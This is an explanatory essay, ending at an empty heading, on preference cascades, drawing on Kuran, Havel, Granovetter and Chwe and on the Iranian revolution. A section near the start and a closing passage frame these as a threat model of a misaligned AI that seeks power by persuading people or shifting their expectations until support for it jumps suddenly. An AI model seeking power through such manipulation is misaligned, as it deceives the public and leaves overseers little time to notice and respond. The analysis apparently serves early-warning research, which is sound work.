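# Preference cascades and sudden shifts in public allegiance

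## Private opinion, public support and the question about AI

In a preference cascade, people publicly switch sides, and each switch makes the next more likely. Most who switch have been hiding their views or waiting for someone else to move first. A government can therefore keep the open support of nearly everyone for years and then lose most of it within weeks. Social scientists have used the idea mainly to explain unexpected revolutions, but it also fits smaller reversals, such as a profession dropping a taboo.

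The economist Timur Kuran developed one of the main theories of such events. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) asked why some revolutions look inevitable afterwards when almost nobody expected them, and took Iran as the most important case. In September 1977 the CIA concluded that the position of Iran's ruler, Shah Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, was very secure. Demonstrations had already begun, but the agency's analysts thought the Shah's police could handle them. Sixteen months later the Shah left for exile, and in February 1979 Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, who had led the opposition from abroad, took power.

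Other intelligence assessments agreed with that September study. *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis, Mid-1977* (Devlin and Jervis, 1979), a review the CIA commissioned to find out what had gone wrong, cites a weekly summary from November 1977 whose writers saw "no serious domestic threat" to the Shah and gave him an excellent chance of ruling into the 1980s. Well into the unrest, in August 1978, CIA analysts still held that Iran was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation, according to *Policy, Perception, and Misperception* (Balzer, 2019). An intelligence estimate drafted that month and later abandoned was titled *Iran: Continuity Through 1985*, according to a memorandum in the CIA's *Intelligence Estimates on Iran*.

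The revolutionaries were little better at foreseeing the Shah's fall. Kuran reports that in the spring of 1978, Khomeini told close associates that the Shah would manage to put out the fire. In December, a month before the Shah left, Khomeini's aides were looking for a country that would take him in when his French visa expired the following April.

This failure may have occurred because Iranians concealed their opposition too well for any observer to measure it, or because observers did not look. Devlin and Jervis give a good deal of support to the second explanation: American officials had almost no contact with Iranians outside the elite, and the CIA's analysts began from a belief that the Shah was strong and his opponents divided. Byrne (2019), in *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution*, adds that diplomats in Tehran did send detailed accounts of the religious opposition, but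 these may never have reached senior officials. In support of the first explanation, Kuran notes that most politically important Iranians rushed to join the single party the Shah founded four years before the revolution, and many later said they had resented having to. Such testimony has a weakness that Kuran himself raises in another context: after a revolution, people can benefit from claiming that they lost faith in the old order early. Both explanations are probably partly true, but bad intelligence work in Washington cannot explain why Khomeini, who had followers all over Iran, also misjudged the Shah's strength.

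### The greengrocer's window

The best-known example of the theory comes from *The Power of the Powerless* (1978) by Václav Havel, a Czech playwright and dissident who became president after communist rule ended. In the essay, a greengrocer puts the slogan "Workers of the world, unite!" in his shop window among the onions and carrots. He has hardly thought about the unity of the workers. He displays the poster because head office sent it with the vegetables, everyone else displays one, and refusing could bring trouble.

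The greengrocer's *private preference* is what he would choose in a secret ballot. His *public preference* is the position he shows to others, here loyalty to the regime. When the two differ because of perceived social or political pressure, he is engaging in what Kuran calls *preference falsification*. The term also applies outside politics. In *Timur Kuran on Why We Lie About Our Beliefs*, an interview with Mounk, Kuran gave the example of a Jew in Spain five hundred years ago who pretended to be a Christian for fear of the Inquisition.

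Havel's greengrocer doesn't quite fit the definition, because he is indifferent to what the poster says and conceals only his reason for displaying it. He would be ashamed to hang up a sign saying that he was afraid and therefore obedient, and a lofty slogan lets him hide this, even from himself. The secret ballot avoids this difficulty because it depends only on what he would pick if nobody could ever find out, whatever he tells himself the rest of the time.

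The pressure on the greengrocer is real but mostly undramatic. Havel writes that if he stopped displaying the slogans and began to speak his mind, he would lose his post as manager and be moved to the warehouse for less pay. He would also lose his chance of a holiday in Bulgaria, and his children might find it harder to get into higher education. Most of the people imposing these penalties would believe in the slogan no more than he does, and would be acting to protect themselves, as he was when he put it up.

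Nobody reads the greengrocer's poster, either. A woman who stops at the window could say whether the shop had tomatoes, but she would probably not remember seeing a slogan. She may have hung a similar one in her office corridor an hour earlier. Havel argues that the posters work in bulk, by forming a background that shows everyone what everyone else is doing. The greengrocer and the office worker help to keep each other obedient, even though neither notices the other's slogan.

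Suppose the greengrocer would take his poster down if half the shops in the street already had, and a bolder neighbour would need to see only two bare windows. (The numbers are an illustration; Havel gives none.) A person's *threshold* is the number or share of others who must act before that person acts too. One bare window may be enough to persuade the boldest shopkeeper to take his poster down, and the second bare window may then persuade the next. If the process keeps going, the result is a preference cascade. It may also stop after two or three shops, with the owners in trouble and the posters back up. The *tipping point* is the level of support above which a movement grows by itself and below which it shrinks back.

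Each person has a threshold and a population has a tipping point, but the general level of unhappiness determines neither. Mounk notes in the interview that one country may be angrier than another and still stay quiet, because the few people willing to go out first never bring out the next group.

*Pluralistic ignorance* is a state in which most people misjudge what most others privately think. Each shopkeeper in a street sees his neighbours' posters and concludes that they are loyal, or at least content, and they conclude the same from his. People who hide their views mislead the government and foreign observers and, in Kuran's words, keep "even each other in the dark".

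*Common knowledge* is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Informing each person privately is not enough to create it. If each shopkeeper received a sealed letter with the true result of a secret poll, showing that most of the street disliked the posters, each would be right about the others. But each might suppose that the others had received no such letter, and leave the poster up. Reading the result aloud to all of them in the market square would remove that doubt. Havel uses the story of the naked emperor to describe the moment when a single person breaks the rules. Everyone in the crowd can already see that the emperor is naked, but when someone says so aloud, they all hear it and see everyone else hear it.

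Havel and Kuran differ over why anyone would go first. In Kuran's theory, a person weighs the rewards and punishments for taking a side against the discomfort of pretending, and changes sides when the balance shifts. Havel finds it hard to imagine a reasonable person taking such a risk because of a calculation about future rewards; his greengrocer snaps one day and acts for his own dignity. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, because a cascade needs someone who will change sides when nobody else has, and that person's discomfort at pretending must already outweigh everything the authorities can do.

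### Two meanings of "winning people over"

When a movement gains supporters, people say it has won them over. This can mean that it changed what they privately want, or only that it changed what they dare to show. The greengrocer might come to despise the regime over ten years and keep his poster up throughout, or he might have despised it from the start and take the poster down because the rest of the street did so the day before.

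Private preferences and public support can change at different speeds. Kuran's examples of things that could change private preferences include an economic downturn, new methods of production, and the arrival of television, which lets people see how other countries are governed. Most such influences work over years and reach different people at different times. What people dare to show can change much faster, because they only need to be persuaded that others are shifting. In Kuran's model, a shift in private views can create the conditions for a revolution but cannot start one by itself. A sudden change in how strong people believe the opposition to be can start one if those conditions exist, but otherwise no change in expectations, however large, will be enough.

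Public support can be a poor guide to private opinion in either direction. It hides opposition before a cascade, and during one it includes people who switched sides without changing their minds. Kuran notes that many supporters of the Shah went over to Khomeini as the Shah's defeat came to seem likely, while those most strongly attached to the Shah held out longest. The new rulers, like the old ones, then cannot tell which of their followers would desert them if power shifted again.

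In practice the two kinds of change mix, and one can lead to the other. Kuran's example in the interview with Mounk is Turkey, where secular politicians kept religion under state control from the 1920s until about the end of the century. Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's movement first drew on resentment that religious Turks had long kept to themselves. Its early policies in office pleased a large majority, and its genuine support grew. Later it became repressive, and Kuran believes that Turks have since become much less religious, which would mean that private opinion has been moving away from the government again. The example is thin evidence, since election results don't reveal how much of a party's vote was old conviction and how much was new, but it does show that a slow shift can contain both kinds of change.

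In Havel's account, public display can also shape private belief. People who take part in the rituals for long enough can come to find them natural and to resent anyone who stays out. If that is right, private preferences are not fixed, and a regime or movement that controls what people show in public may in time change what they want.

### Why the timing matters for AI

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. Such a system might seek power by technical means, such as breaking into computers, or through voters, employees, officials or soldiers who support the system itself, or a leader or movement it favours. Anyone who wanted to prevent this would need time to notice it, agree on a response and carry it out. How much time they had would depend on how quickly support grew. If the AI had to change many people's private opinions, its growing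 support would probably show up in polls and elections, and there might be years in which to react. If enough people already held the views it needed, or would go along once they thought others had, the AI might only have to change their expectations, and the time between the first visible sign and a loss of control could be very short. The guiding question is whether power won by persuasion grows steadily, or grows slowly and then abruptly in a way that an AI could trigger. Almost all the evidence comes from human movements and applies to AI only by analogy.

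Open support can grow along three different time paths. The simplest is steady growth, in which each month brings about as many new open supporters as the month before. This should occur where people face little penalty for showing support, because they have little reason to hide what they think and their public preferences stay close to their private ones. Kuran accepts that some deep conflicts come into the open gradually and take a long time to resolve, and gives regime change through prolonged civil war as an example. On this path, extending the recent trend in a straight line gives a fairly accurate forecast.

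Support can also grow slowly in plain view and then jump, and Iran in 1978 was close to this pattern. Balzer recounts that in January a Tehran newspaper attacked Khomeini as a foreign agent, seminary students in Qom rioted, and within three weeks the American embassy was reporting that the religious establishment might be in its strongest position since 1963. Protest spread, then subsided for a time in midyear. By early November oilfield strikes were endangering the economy, the Shah had appointed a military government, and the CIA had concluded that he might fall. The earlier warnings were easy to misread because the protests seemed minor while they were small, and each pause looked like the end of them. Devlin and Jervis describe a State Department paper, written after a lull in mid-September, whose drafters decided that the Shah no longer seemed to be in immediate danger.

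The last path shows no visible change before the jump. Every window in the street has its poster on Monday, and by Friday there is none. Whole countries seldom change this way, and both Iran and Russia had strikes or riots well before their regimes fell. Particular groups within them may come closer. According to Kuran, both friends and enemies of the Tsar in Petrograd in early 1917 thought they could rely on the army to protect him. The soldiers hated their conditions, but they always had, and nobody expected them to lead a revolt. When the garrison met the crowds, its regiments fell apart, and the dynasty fell within four days of the start of the uprising.

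Before a sudden jump, public support looks exactly as it would if people were content. Slow growth that will later speed up looks just like steady growth until it does. An observer who sees only public support can't distinguish these cases in advance without some measure of what people privately think and what they expect others to do.

The famous surprises also don't show how common sudden shifts are. Kuran chose to study only revolutions that nobody anticipated, and compares this to medical research on why people who seem healthy die of heart attacks. Devlin and Jervis raise the same problem about intelligence work, where agencies hold reviews when a government falls unexpectedly but rarely when a government they expected to fall survives. The few observers who thought the Shah was weak were right in 1978, but Devlin and Jervis suspect that some of them had wrongly predicted his fall several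 times before.

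## Threshold models of crowd behaviour

Whether one shopkeeper clearing his window leads the whole street to do the same depends on how thresholds vary among the shopkeepers. The sociologist Mark Granovetter worked out this relationship in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), using riots as his main example. The larger a riot, the smaller each rioter's risk of arrest, so a person who would never start a riot may join one that is already large. Granovetter adapted the idea from the economist Thomas Schelling, in whose models of segregation each household leaves its neighbourhood once enough others of its own colour have left.

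In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, one person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0, the instigator, breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins in. That makes two rioters, which is enough for the person with threshold 2, and the chain continues until all 100 are rioting.

Replacing the person whose threshold is 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 stops the riot from spreading. The instigator still breaks a window, but everyone else needs to see at least two rioters before joining, and there is only one. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing a crowd of radicals in the first case and a demented troublemaker watched by solid citizens in the second, although the two crowds are almost the same.

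One crowd can be much more willing to act than another and still do less. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) describes a group in which every member has a threshold of 1. Each would join once one other person had acted, but nobody will go first, so nobody acts.

### From thresholds to outcomes

To handle any crowd, let r(t) be the share of people rioting after t rounds, and let F(x) be the share whose thresholds are x or lower. (F is the cumulative distribution of thresholds.) If 60% are rioting now, the rioters in the next round will be everyone whose threshold is 60% or less. The general rule is therefore

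r(t+1) = F(r(t)).

The riot reaches equilibrium and stops growing when F(r) = r. In the first crowd, F(0) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, and so on, with F(r) staying one person ahead of r until everyone has joined. In the second crowd, F(1%) is still 1%, so the riot stops at 1% of the crowd.

On a graph of the rule, the horizontal axis shows the share rioting now and the vertical axis shows the share rioting in the next round. F is a rising curve, and the two shares are equal along a straight diagonal line. Where the curve lies above the diagonal, the riot grows, and the gap between them is the share of the crowd about to join. Where the curve lies below it, some rioters have thresholds higher than the current turnout, so the riot shrinks if people are free to leave.

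The equilibria are the points where the curve meets the diagonal. If the curve crosses from above the diagonal to below it, the equilibrium is stable. A few extra rioters will soon go home, and if a few leave, others will replace them. If the curve crosses from below to above, the equilibrium is unstable and marks the tipping point. A few extra rioters attract more, and a few departures cause more. The curve for Granovetter's first crowd runs just one person above the diagonal for its whole length, which is why replacing one person was enough to make the curve touch the diagonal.

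Ishikawa and Fontanari (2026), in *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations*, model a very large population in which most people have middling thresholds and a *committed minority* keeps to one position whatever others do. Their formula gives a final turnout of about 6% if 5% of the population are committed activists, 17% if 10% are, and 22% if 11% are. At 12%, everyone joins. This happens because adding activists raises the stable equilibrium and lowers the tipping point. With 10% activists, the tipping point is at a turnout of 33%, far above the 17% where the movement stalls. When activists make up one ninth of the population, the two points meet at 25%. With a larger share of activists, neither point exists, and the movement grows until it includes everyone. Laboratory experiments have measured tipping points in small groups of people.

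Granovetter's example of a jump keeps the average threshold fixed. He gave 100 people a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of thresholds with an average of 25, and varied only the standard deviation, which measures how widely thresholds spread around the average. As the spread widens, the equilibrium number of rioters rises gradually to about six, then jumps to nearly 100 at a standard deviation of about 12.2. A wider spread helps a riot to start because it gives more people very low thresholds. A very wide spread also creates many people who will never join, so after the jump the number declines slowly towards 50. Granovetter concedes that there is no obvious sociological reason for so sudden a jump. The change in the crowd could be so slight, such as a few people arriving or leaving, that nobody would suspect it as the cause.

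### Why growth can be slow and then abrupt

Just past the jump, a full riot is certain but may take a long time to develop. Suppose the thresholds again follow a bell curve, now with a standard deviation of 13, in a crowd large enough for chance to average out. Starting from zero, the percentage of people rioting rises round by round as follows: 3, 4, 6, 7, 8, 10, 12, 16, 23, 45, 94, 100. After eight rounds 84% of people are still onlookers, and three rounds later only 6% are. Nobody's threshold changes during these rounds, and no new event causes the acceleration.

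Growth is slowest at around 6% because the curve passes closest to the diagonal there. Let r₀ be the turnout at which the gap is narrowest, let ε be the size of the gap at that point, and let a describe how quickly the gap widens on either side. Near r₀, the share of people joining in each round is then roughly

F(r) − r ≈ ε + a(r − r₀)².

If each round adds only a little, growth is nearly continuous, and the time needed to cross a short stretch is its length divided by the speed of growth. Adding up all the stretches means integrating 1/(ε + a(r − r₀)²), which gives arctan((r − r₀)√(a/ε)) divided by √(aε). The arctangent goes from about −π/2 well below the narrow place to about π/2 well above it, so the whole passage takes about

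π/√(aε) rounds.

With a = 1, the passage takes about 31 rounds if ε is 0.01 and 314 if ε is 0.0001, so a gap a hundred times narrower makes it ten times longer. Turnout is within √(ε/a) of the narrowest point for half of that time. In the slower case, it rises by only two percentage points over those 157 rounds.

For the crowd with a standard deviation of 13, the formula gives 12 rounds, which matches the sequence above. At 12.3 it gives about 36, and at 12.2 the riot never gets past 6%. The same inverse square-root law holds for many other processes in which a stable and an unstable equilibrium have just merged and disappeared. *Scaling of Saddle-Node Bifurcations* (2008) calls the law well known and notes that the narrow place is also called a "ghost" of the lost equilibrium. *Dynamical mechanism behind ghosts unveiled in a map complexification* (2021) analyses the law for processes that,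 like Granovetter's, advance in separate steps.

An observer could hardly tell a movement in the narrow stretch from one that has stopped. When ε is 0.0001, only one person in 10,000 joins per round at the slowest point, far too few to show up in an opinion poll.

Threshold models can produce steady growth as well as slow growth followed by a jump. Granovetter's first crowd gains exactly one rioter per round from beginning to end, so steady growth in public support doesn't rule out a cascade. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts, which might be a minute in a crowded square or weeks among people who hear of protests only by rumour. Anything that lets people see each other's choices sooner would shorten both the slow and fast phases.

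### When people see only their own contacts

The basic rule assumes that everyone can see the whole crowd and gives each person in it equal weight. Granovetter also tried counting friends double. Consider a woman with a threshold of 50% in a crowd of 100, 48 of whom are rioting. Under the basic rule, she stays out. But if she knows 20 of the people there, and 15 of those 20 are rioting, the rioters count as 63 and the whole crowd as 120. The weighted share is 52.5%, so she joins. When Granovetter and his colleagues simulated such friendships, the evenly spaced crowd most often ended with a single rioter instead of 100. The altered crowd, which had stopped at one rioter under the basic rule, rarely got beyond five or ten.

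Chwe's *Structure and Strategy in Collective Action* (1999) made a larger change to the model by assuming that people know only their contacts' thresholds and act only if they are certain that enough others will. Chwe's *Rational Ritual* (2003) gives an example with four people, each willing to act if at least three of the four do. Suppose first that the links between them form a square, so that each person talks to two neighbours. Each person knows that three people, including themselves, are willing, but can't be certain that either neighbour will act, because each neighbour's decision also depends on the person at the far corner, whose threshold the first person doesn't know. As a result, nobody acts.

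If three of them are linked in a triangle and the fourth is linked to one corner, there are still four links. Each member of the triangle knows that the other two are willing and that those two know this about each other. Their willingness is common knowledge among the three, so they act, while the fourth stays at home.

By the same reasoning, Granovetter's second crowd can also riot. If the two people with a threshold of 2 know each other's thresholds, they can join the instigator together. That makes three rioters, and the others then join in turn until all 100 are rioting. According to Chwe, the finding that the outcome depends on a few early joiners relies heavily on the assumption that communication runs only one way. Chwe (2000) concludes in *Communication and Coordination in Social Networks* that networks help people coordinate by letting later joiners learn about earlier ones and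 by creating common knowledge among those who join at the same stage.

Close friends tend to know each other's friends, so their ties form many triangles. In Chwe's simulations, close ties were better for starting a revolt when thresholds were low, and scattered acquaintances were better when thresholds were high. Some evidence from a real campaign comes from the sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied volunteers for Freedom Summer, the 1964 civil rights campaign in Mississippi. Chwe reports that volunteers with a strong tie to another potential participant were more likely to take part, while weak ties made no difference. The effect of strong ties disappeared once McAdam and a colleague accounted for membership of organisations. Chwe suggests that strong ties and organisational membership may both indicate that a person belongs to a group whose members know that the others are willing, but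 the surveys did not ask about this directly.

If people respond to the share of their contacts who have acted, each additional contact dilutes the influence of the others. *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades* (2026) describes how extra connections therefore help cascades spread at first but eventually suppress them.

### How much depends on one person

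Even if thresholds are evenly spread across a city, they are unlikely to be evenly spread in a crowd that forms there at random. Granovetter calculated the outcomes for random crowds of 100. In 37% of them, nobody would have a threshold of 0, so nobody would riot. Another 14% would have one instigator but nobody with a threshold of 1. About half of the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter.

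Guaranteeing one instigator does not make a full cascade likely. If the other 99 people's thresholds are drawn at random, the chance that everyone joins is 1 in 100, according to a formula from Ishikawa and Fontanari. With ten guaranteed instigators, it is 1 in 10. *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (2026) notes that having many people with low thresholds is not enough, because at every intermediate size someone who has not yet joined must have a threshold low enough to join next. Repeated attempts can make up for poor odds. If each gathering has a 10% chance of becoming a large riot, ten gatherings have a 65% chance of producing at least one.

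These results suggest that a cascade depends on exactly who is present. Macy and Evtushenko tested whether this holds when turnout affects only the probability that a person takes part. In their simulations, someone whose threshold is exactly met joins half the time. The chance falls to 12% if the threshold is ten percentage points above the current turnout, and to 2% at twenty points. Participants can also drop out.

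They applied this to Granovetter's crowd with a bell-shaped distribution of thresholds, at the critical standard deviation of 12.2, drawing 100 samples of 100 people. With fixed thresholds, about a quarter of the crowds rioted almost to the last person, and the riot failed to spread in the rest. Adding some randomness to individuals' behaviour made the group outcome more predictable, as virtually everyone in every crowd joined within about 25 rounds.

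This happens because people who join early by chance fill the gaps where a cascade would have stopped. In a large crowd, this randomness has the same average effect as a wider spread of thresholds. Here it raises the effective standard deviation from 12.2 to about 15, well past the point where the outcome jumps. The tipping point still exists, but it has moved. Macy and Evtushenko's wider results fit this explanation. Some crowds that had reliably failed for lack of instigators became unpredictable, because people occasionally acted without waiting for others and set them off. Macy and Evtushenko call this spontaneous instigation and suggest it may help explain surprises such as the collapse of the Soviet Union.

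The effect of randomness depends on group size. Among ten people, it made outcomes only slightly more predictable, whereas among 1,000 everyone joined within ten rounds. The claim that a cascade depends on one person is therefore most plausible for small groups, which in politics might include a cabinet or a military council. In a large population, one missing person matters little because someone else will probably act before their threshold is reached. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) shows that a single instigator cannot start mass action in a large population with too few low-threshold people. Where there are enough such people, an individual probably has more influence on when a cascade starts than on whether it does.

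### The problem of measuring thresholds

All of these predictions depend on the distribution of thresholds, which almost nobody knows, because a threshold is a disposition to act in circumstances that may never arise. Granovetter suggested inferring thresholds from the order in which people join, so the tenth person to join would have a threshold of nine. He admitted that this was "tautological", since thresholds inferred this way always reproduce the order they came from. The order can also be misleading. In Chwe's simulations of 30 people who gradually learned about each other, early joiners tended to have low thresholds, but late joiners did not necessarily have high ones, because people's positions in the network also affected when they joined.

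A better test is to estimate thresholds in one place and use them to predict what happens in another. Granovetter describes an attempt by David Dozier, who had records of when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning between 1964 and 1973. Dozier estimated how thresholds related to the women's characteristics in 18 villages and used this to predict adoption in the other five. The model did worse than ordinary statistical methods when the characteristics explained less than half of the variation in thresholds, but far better when they explained more than half, and many of its predictions were then nearly perfect. But Dozier could not have measured some of the characteristics before adoption began, so this was not a real forecast.

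A sudden mass change can also happen without a cascade. Granovetter borrows the sociologist Max Weber's example of people on a street who all put up their umbrellas at the same moment because it has started to rain. A lost war or a sharp rise in food prices could affect a whole population in much the same way. To tell this apart from a cascade, a researcher needs to know what people had seen others do before acting themselves, as well as how many acted and when.

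Thresholds can also change during the event. The arrival of police makes rioting more dangerous for everyone, but may make it more attractive to a few. A single threshold also cannot describe cautious people who might join when half the crowd is rioting but leave when the share passes 90%, for fear that so large a riot will bring reprisals. Granovetter's model takes thresholds as given, whereas Kuran's theory derives them from people's private preferences and the pressure to hide those preferences.

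## Kuran's model of hidden opposition

In Kuran's 1989 model, two parties compete over how to run a country. The government stands for position 0 and the opposition for position 1, and neither will change its programme. Everyone else has a private preference, x, between 0 and 1, and chooses a public preference, y.

Kuran gives people two reasons for preferring one y to another. *Reputational utility* is what they gain from having others know them as supporters of a side. It grows with that side's share of public support, partly because the members of a large movement can give each other more company and backing. *Integrity utility* is what they gain from showing what they really think, and it shrinks as y moves away from x. A person's total satisfaction is the sum of the two:

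V = R(y) + N(1 − |x − y|).

R(y) equals f(s) for a government supporter and F(S) for an opposition supporter, where s and S are the government's and the opposition's shares of support. N rises as y gets closer to x and is highest when y = x. People who back neither side get no reputational utility, and Kuran assumes that they would always do better to pick one. Everyone in the model therefore chooses either 0 or 1.

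V excludes the benefit of living under a better government. One person's support has almost no effect on who governs, so Kuran assumes that people ignore this benefit when choosing a side. Gordon Tullock had already built a theory of revolution on the same assumption, but without integrity utility. In Tullock's theory, people change sides as soon as the opposition offers better rewards, even if they loathe its programme. If everyone faced the same rewards, they would all switch at once. Integrity utility gives people different thresholds, which fits the gradual desertion of the Shah by his supporters.

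### From private preferences to thresholds

Let Sᵉ be the share of support that people expect the opposition to have. A person is indifferent between the two sides when

f(1 − Sᵉ) − F(Sᵉ) = N(x) − N(1 − x).

The left-hand side is the extra reward for backing the government, which falls as people expect the opposition to be larger. The right-hand side is the extra comfort of backing the opposition, which is greater for people whose private preference is closer to 1. Solving for x gives what Kuran calls the threshold function, x(Sᵉ). People with private preferences above x(Sᵉ) side with the opposition, and those below it side with the government.

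As an illustration with numbers that are not Kuran's, suppose N(z) = z and each side's reward is 1.5 times its share of support. Then x(Sᵉ) = 1.25 − 1.5Sᵉ. Someone with a private preference of 0.5, who is torn between the two programmes, changes sides when the opposition's expected share reaches 50%, and someone at 0.8 does so at 30%. A person at 1 wants everything the opposition wants, but still backs the government until the expected share reaches about 17%. If the expected share is lower than that, nobody opposes the government in public.

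The remaining ingredient is the distribution of private preferences. Let g(x) be the share of people whose private preference is higher than x. The opposition's actual support is then

S = g(x(Sᵉ)).

The country is in equilibrium when S = Sᵉ, because people then see the level of support they expected and have no reason to switch. If they expect each round to look like the last one, support changes according to Granovetter's rule, with g(x(Sᵉ)) in place of F. Kuran adds an explanation of where the curve comes from, and therefore of what could move it.

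These shares are weighted by influence. Each person i has a weight wᵢ, the weights add up to 1, and the balance of power depends on the weighted sum of public preferences, Y = Σwᵢyᵢ. In Kuran's example, a lieutenant stationed in the capital counts for more than a peasant in a remote region. Once the opposition has more than half of the weighted support, it dominates the government, so a small but influential group could carry out a revolution. Khomeini seems to have understood this. He told his followers to appeal to the hearts of the soldiers in the Shah's army of 700,000, even if the soldiers fired on them. One drawback is that a single number has to measure both who holds power and what people think is safe. Somebody deciding whether to join a march may pay more attention to the size of the crowd than to its influence.

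### An imaginary country approaches revolution

Kuran draws the two curves for an imaginary country and then moves them. At the start, nobody opposes the government openly. Half of the population, by weight, has private preferences between 0.25 and 0.5, and only 20% are above 0.5. If a rumour convinces everyone that the opposition has 70% support, the threshold for joining it is 0.5, so only the 20% above 0.5 join. People see that the rumour was wrong and lower their expectations, so fewer want to join, and the country returns to unanimous public support for the government. Any other rumour, however exaggerated, would have the same result, because the opposition's actual support always falls short of what people expected.

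Next, private opinion moves towards the opposition. Unanimous support for the government is still an equilibrium, but there is now a second stable one, with the opposition at 80%. The tipping point between them is 50%. If people expected the opposition to have 40% support, its support would fall back to zero, but if they expected 60%, it would rise to 80%.

Then the opposition becomes better at rewarding its supporters, for instance with money from abroad. The tipping point falls to 20%, though nobody has openly changed sides so far. A movement that passes 20% will grow until it includes everyone.

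Kuran uses an index of revolutionary potential, S*, to measure how much has changed. S* is the shift in support that a revolution would bring minus the jump in expected support needed to start one, both as fractions of the largest possible shift. S* is 0 at the start, because no revolution is possible. It rises to 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 after the change in private opinion, and to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 after the change in rewards. The table includes two other cases that Kuran considers.

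| Situation | Open opposition | Tipping point | Opposition after a revolution | S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | none | none | 0 |
| Private opinion moves towards the opposition | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| The opposition's rewards also improve | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Private opinion then moves further | 0 | 0.15 | 1 | 0.85 |
| Private opinion as at the start, but a drastic change in rewards | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |

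S* is a poor guide to how close a revolution is. In every row with a tipping point, it equals the opposition's final share minus the tipping point, because the current level of open opposition cancels out. If the tipping point is 20% and a revolution would bring in everyone, S* is 0.8 whether open opposition currently stands at zero or 19%. Kuran also considers a shift in rewards so large that the government's support can no longer hold and the only equilibrium left is unanimous support for the opposition. S* is then 0, as it was in the country where revolution was impossible.

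A victory won this way could also be reversed, because some of the new supporters still privately prefer the old government, and a cascade could run in the other direction if the new rulers relaxed their control. Kuran suggests this is a major reason revolutionary governments turn on people who helped them take power. In Iran, the new government executed or imprisoned thousands of people who had joined the demonstrations before victory seemed assured. Fear of a reverse cascade is a plausible motive, though the executions could equally reflect an ordinary struggle between factions that had agreed only on removing the Shah.

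### What can start a revolution

Three things can change in the model: what people expect of others, what rewards and punishments they face, and what they privately want.

A change in expectations can start a revolution only if a tipping point already exists. If the tipping point is 20%, a revolution would start once people were convinced that slightly more than a fifth of the country, by weight, supported the opposition. People with private preferences near 1 would switch first, and their switching would lead others to follow. Ordinary citizens are unlikely to discover the hidden support, because a poll costs money and most of the benefit goes to other people. Kuran therefore gives opposition leaders the job of publicising it. Khomeini organised strikes and demonstrations to make supporters of the status quo believe that the Shah would soon fall.

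A change in rewards and punishments can create a tipping point, and a large enough change can also remove the government's equilibrium and start the revolution. Kuran thinks an easing of repression did much to set off the revolutions in France and Iran. The Shah did not want to appear to give in to pressure from the American president, Jimmy Carter, over human rights, so he gave the press more freedom and allowed open trials for civilians brought before military tribunals. These measures were popular, but they also made it safer to criticise him. But a drastic change in rewards can also have very little effect. In the last row of the table, most people still privately prefer the government, and open opposition rises only from nothing to 5%.

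According to Kuran, a change in private preferences can prepare a revolution but cannot start one. In the fourth row of the table, 20% of the population have a private preference of 1, and all of them still support the government in public. Kuran cites David Snyder and Charles Tilly, who studied France between 1830 and 1960 and found no correlation between mass discontent and collective violence. Their finding is evidence against the idea that discontent leads directly to revolt, but it does not rule out a smaller role in starting one.

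These influences are hard to separate in Kuran's historical cases. In the last year and a half of the Shah's rule, repression eased, Khomeini persuaded many Iranians that they would be better off under an Islamic government, and growing demonstrations changed what people expected. These events fit the model, but they would also fit a version in which private persuasion mattered more. Kuran did not estimate either curve for Iran or any other country.

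### The ten-person example

Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991), a later article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, gives an example that seems to contradict the claim about private preferences. In an imagined society of ten people, one person opposes the government whatever anyone else does, so open opposition stands at 10%. The next-boldest person has a threshold of 20% and stays loyal. When her threshold falls to 10%, she changes sides. Opposition rises to 20%, which is enough to bring in a third person, whose move brings in another. If nobody else had been willing to join at 20%, the movement would have stopped at two people.

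Her threshold could have fallen because the penalties became lighter or because she came to dislike the government more. In the second case, a change in one person's private preference started the cascade. A footnote in the article refers readers to the 1989 paper, which develops the theory more fully, so Kuran apparently regarded the two as versions of one theory.

They differ because the 1989 argument assumes that even the government's fiercest opponent will not go first. In the notation of that model, this requires

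N(1) − N(0) < f(1) − F(0).

The left-hand side is the most integrity anyone can gain by switching, and the right-hand side is the rewards they lose by switching alone. In the numerical illustration above, the gain is 1 and the loss is 1.5. Even if a persuasive campaign moved everyone's private preference to 1, nobody would switch until the opposition's expected share reached 17%. If integrity mattered twice as much, the greatest possible gain would be 2, and anyone with a private preference above 0.875 would oppose the government alone. Persuading people to move past that point could then start a cascade.

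One of the 1989 examples also breaks the rule. In the last row of the table, 5% of the population already oppose the government openly, and the tipping point is 25%. If enough people with middling private preferences moved towards the opposition, the curve would rise above the diagonal everywhere between those two points. The equilibrium at 5% and the tipping point would both disappear, as they do in Granovetter's model when the spread of thresholds widens. The change in private opinion alone would then make the opposition grow until it included everyone. Kuran's claim therefore holds when nobody openly opposes the government and nobody is willing to start. Most repressive governments have at least a few open dissidents, so the 1991 assumption is probably more realistic.

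If nobody is willing to dissent first, a movement that relies on persuasion could fully convince a fifth of a country and still have no open supporters. To gain them, it would also have to reveal its hidden support or change the penalties for dissent, and anyone hoping to stop it could watch for those steps. If some people already dissent openly, persuasion may be enough, and the conversion that starts the cascade may be no different from the thousands before it. The same would be true if an AI system were doing the persuading.

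The effect of persuasion also depends on who is persuaded. In the ten-person society, lowering a cautious person's threshold from 80 to 50 would have no visible effect, but lowering the next-boldest person's threshold by ten points would bring nearly everyone into open opposition. A persuader who doesn't know people's thresholds can't pick out that person, but could reach her by persuading many people.

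### Do the fiercest opponents move first?

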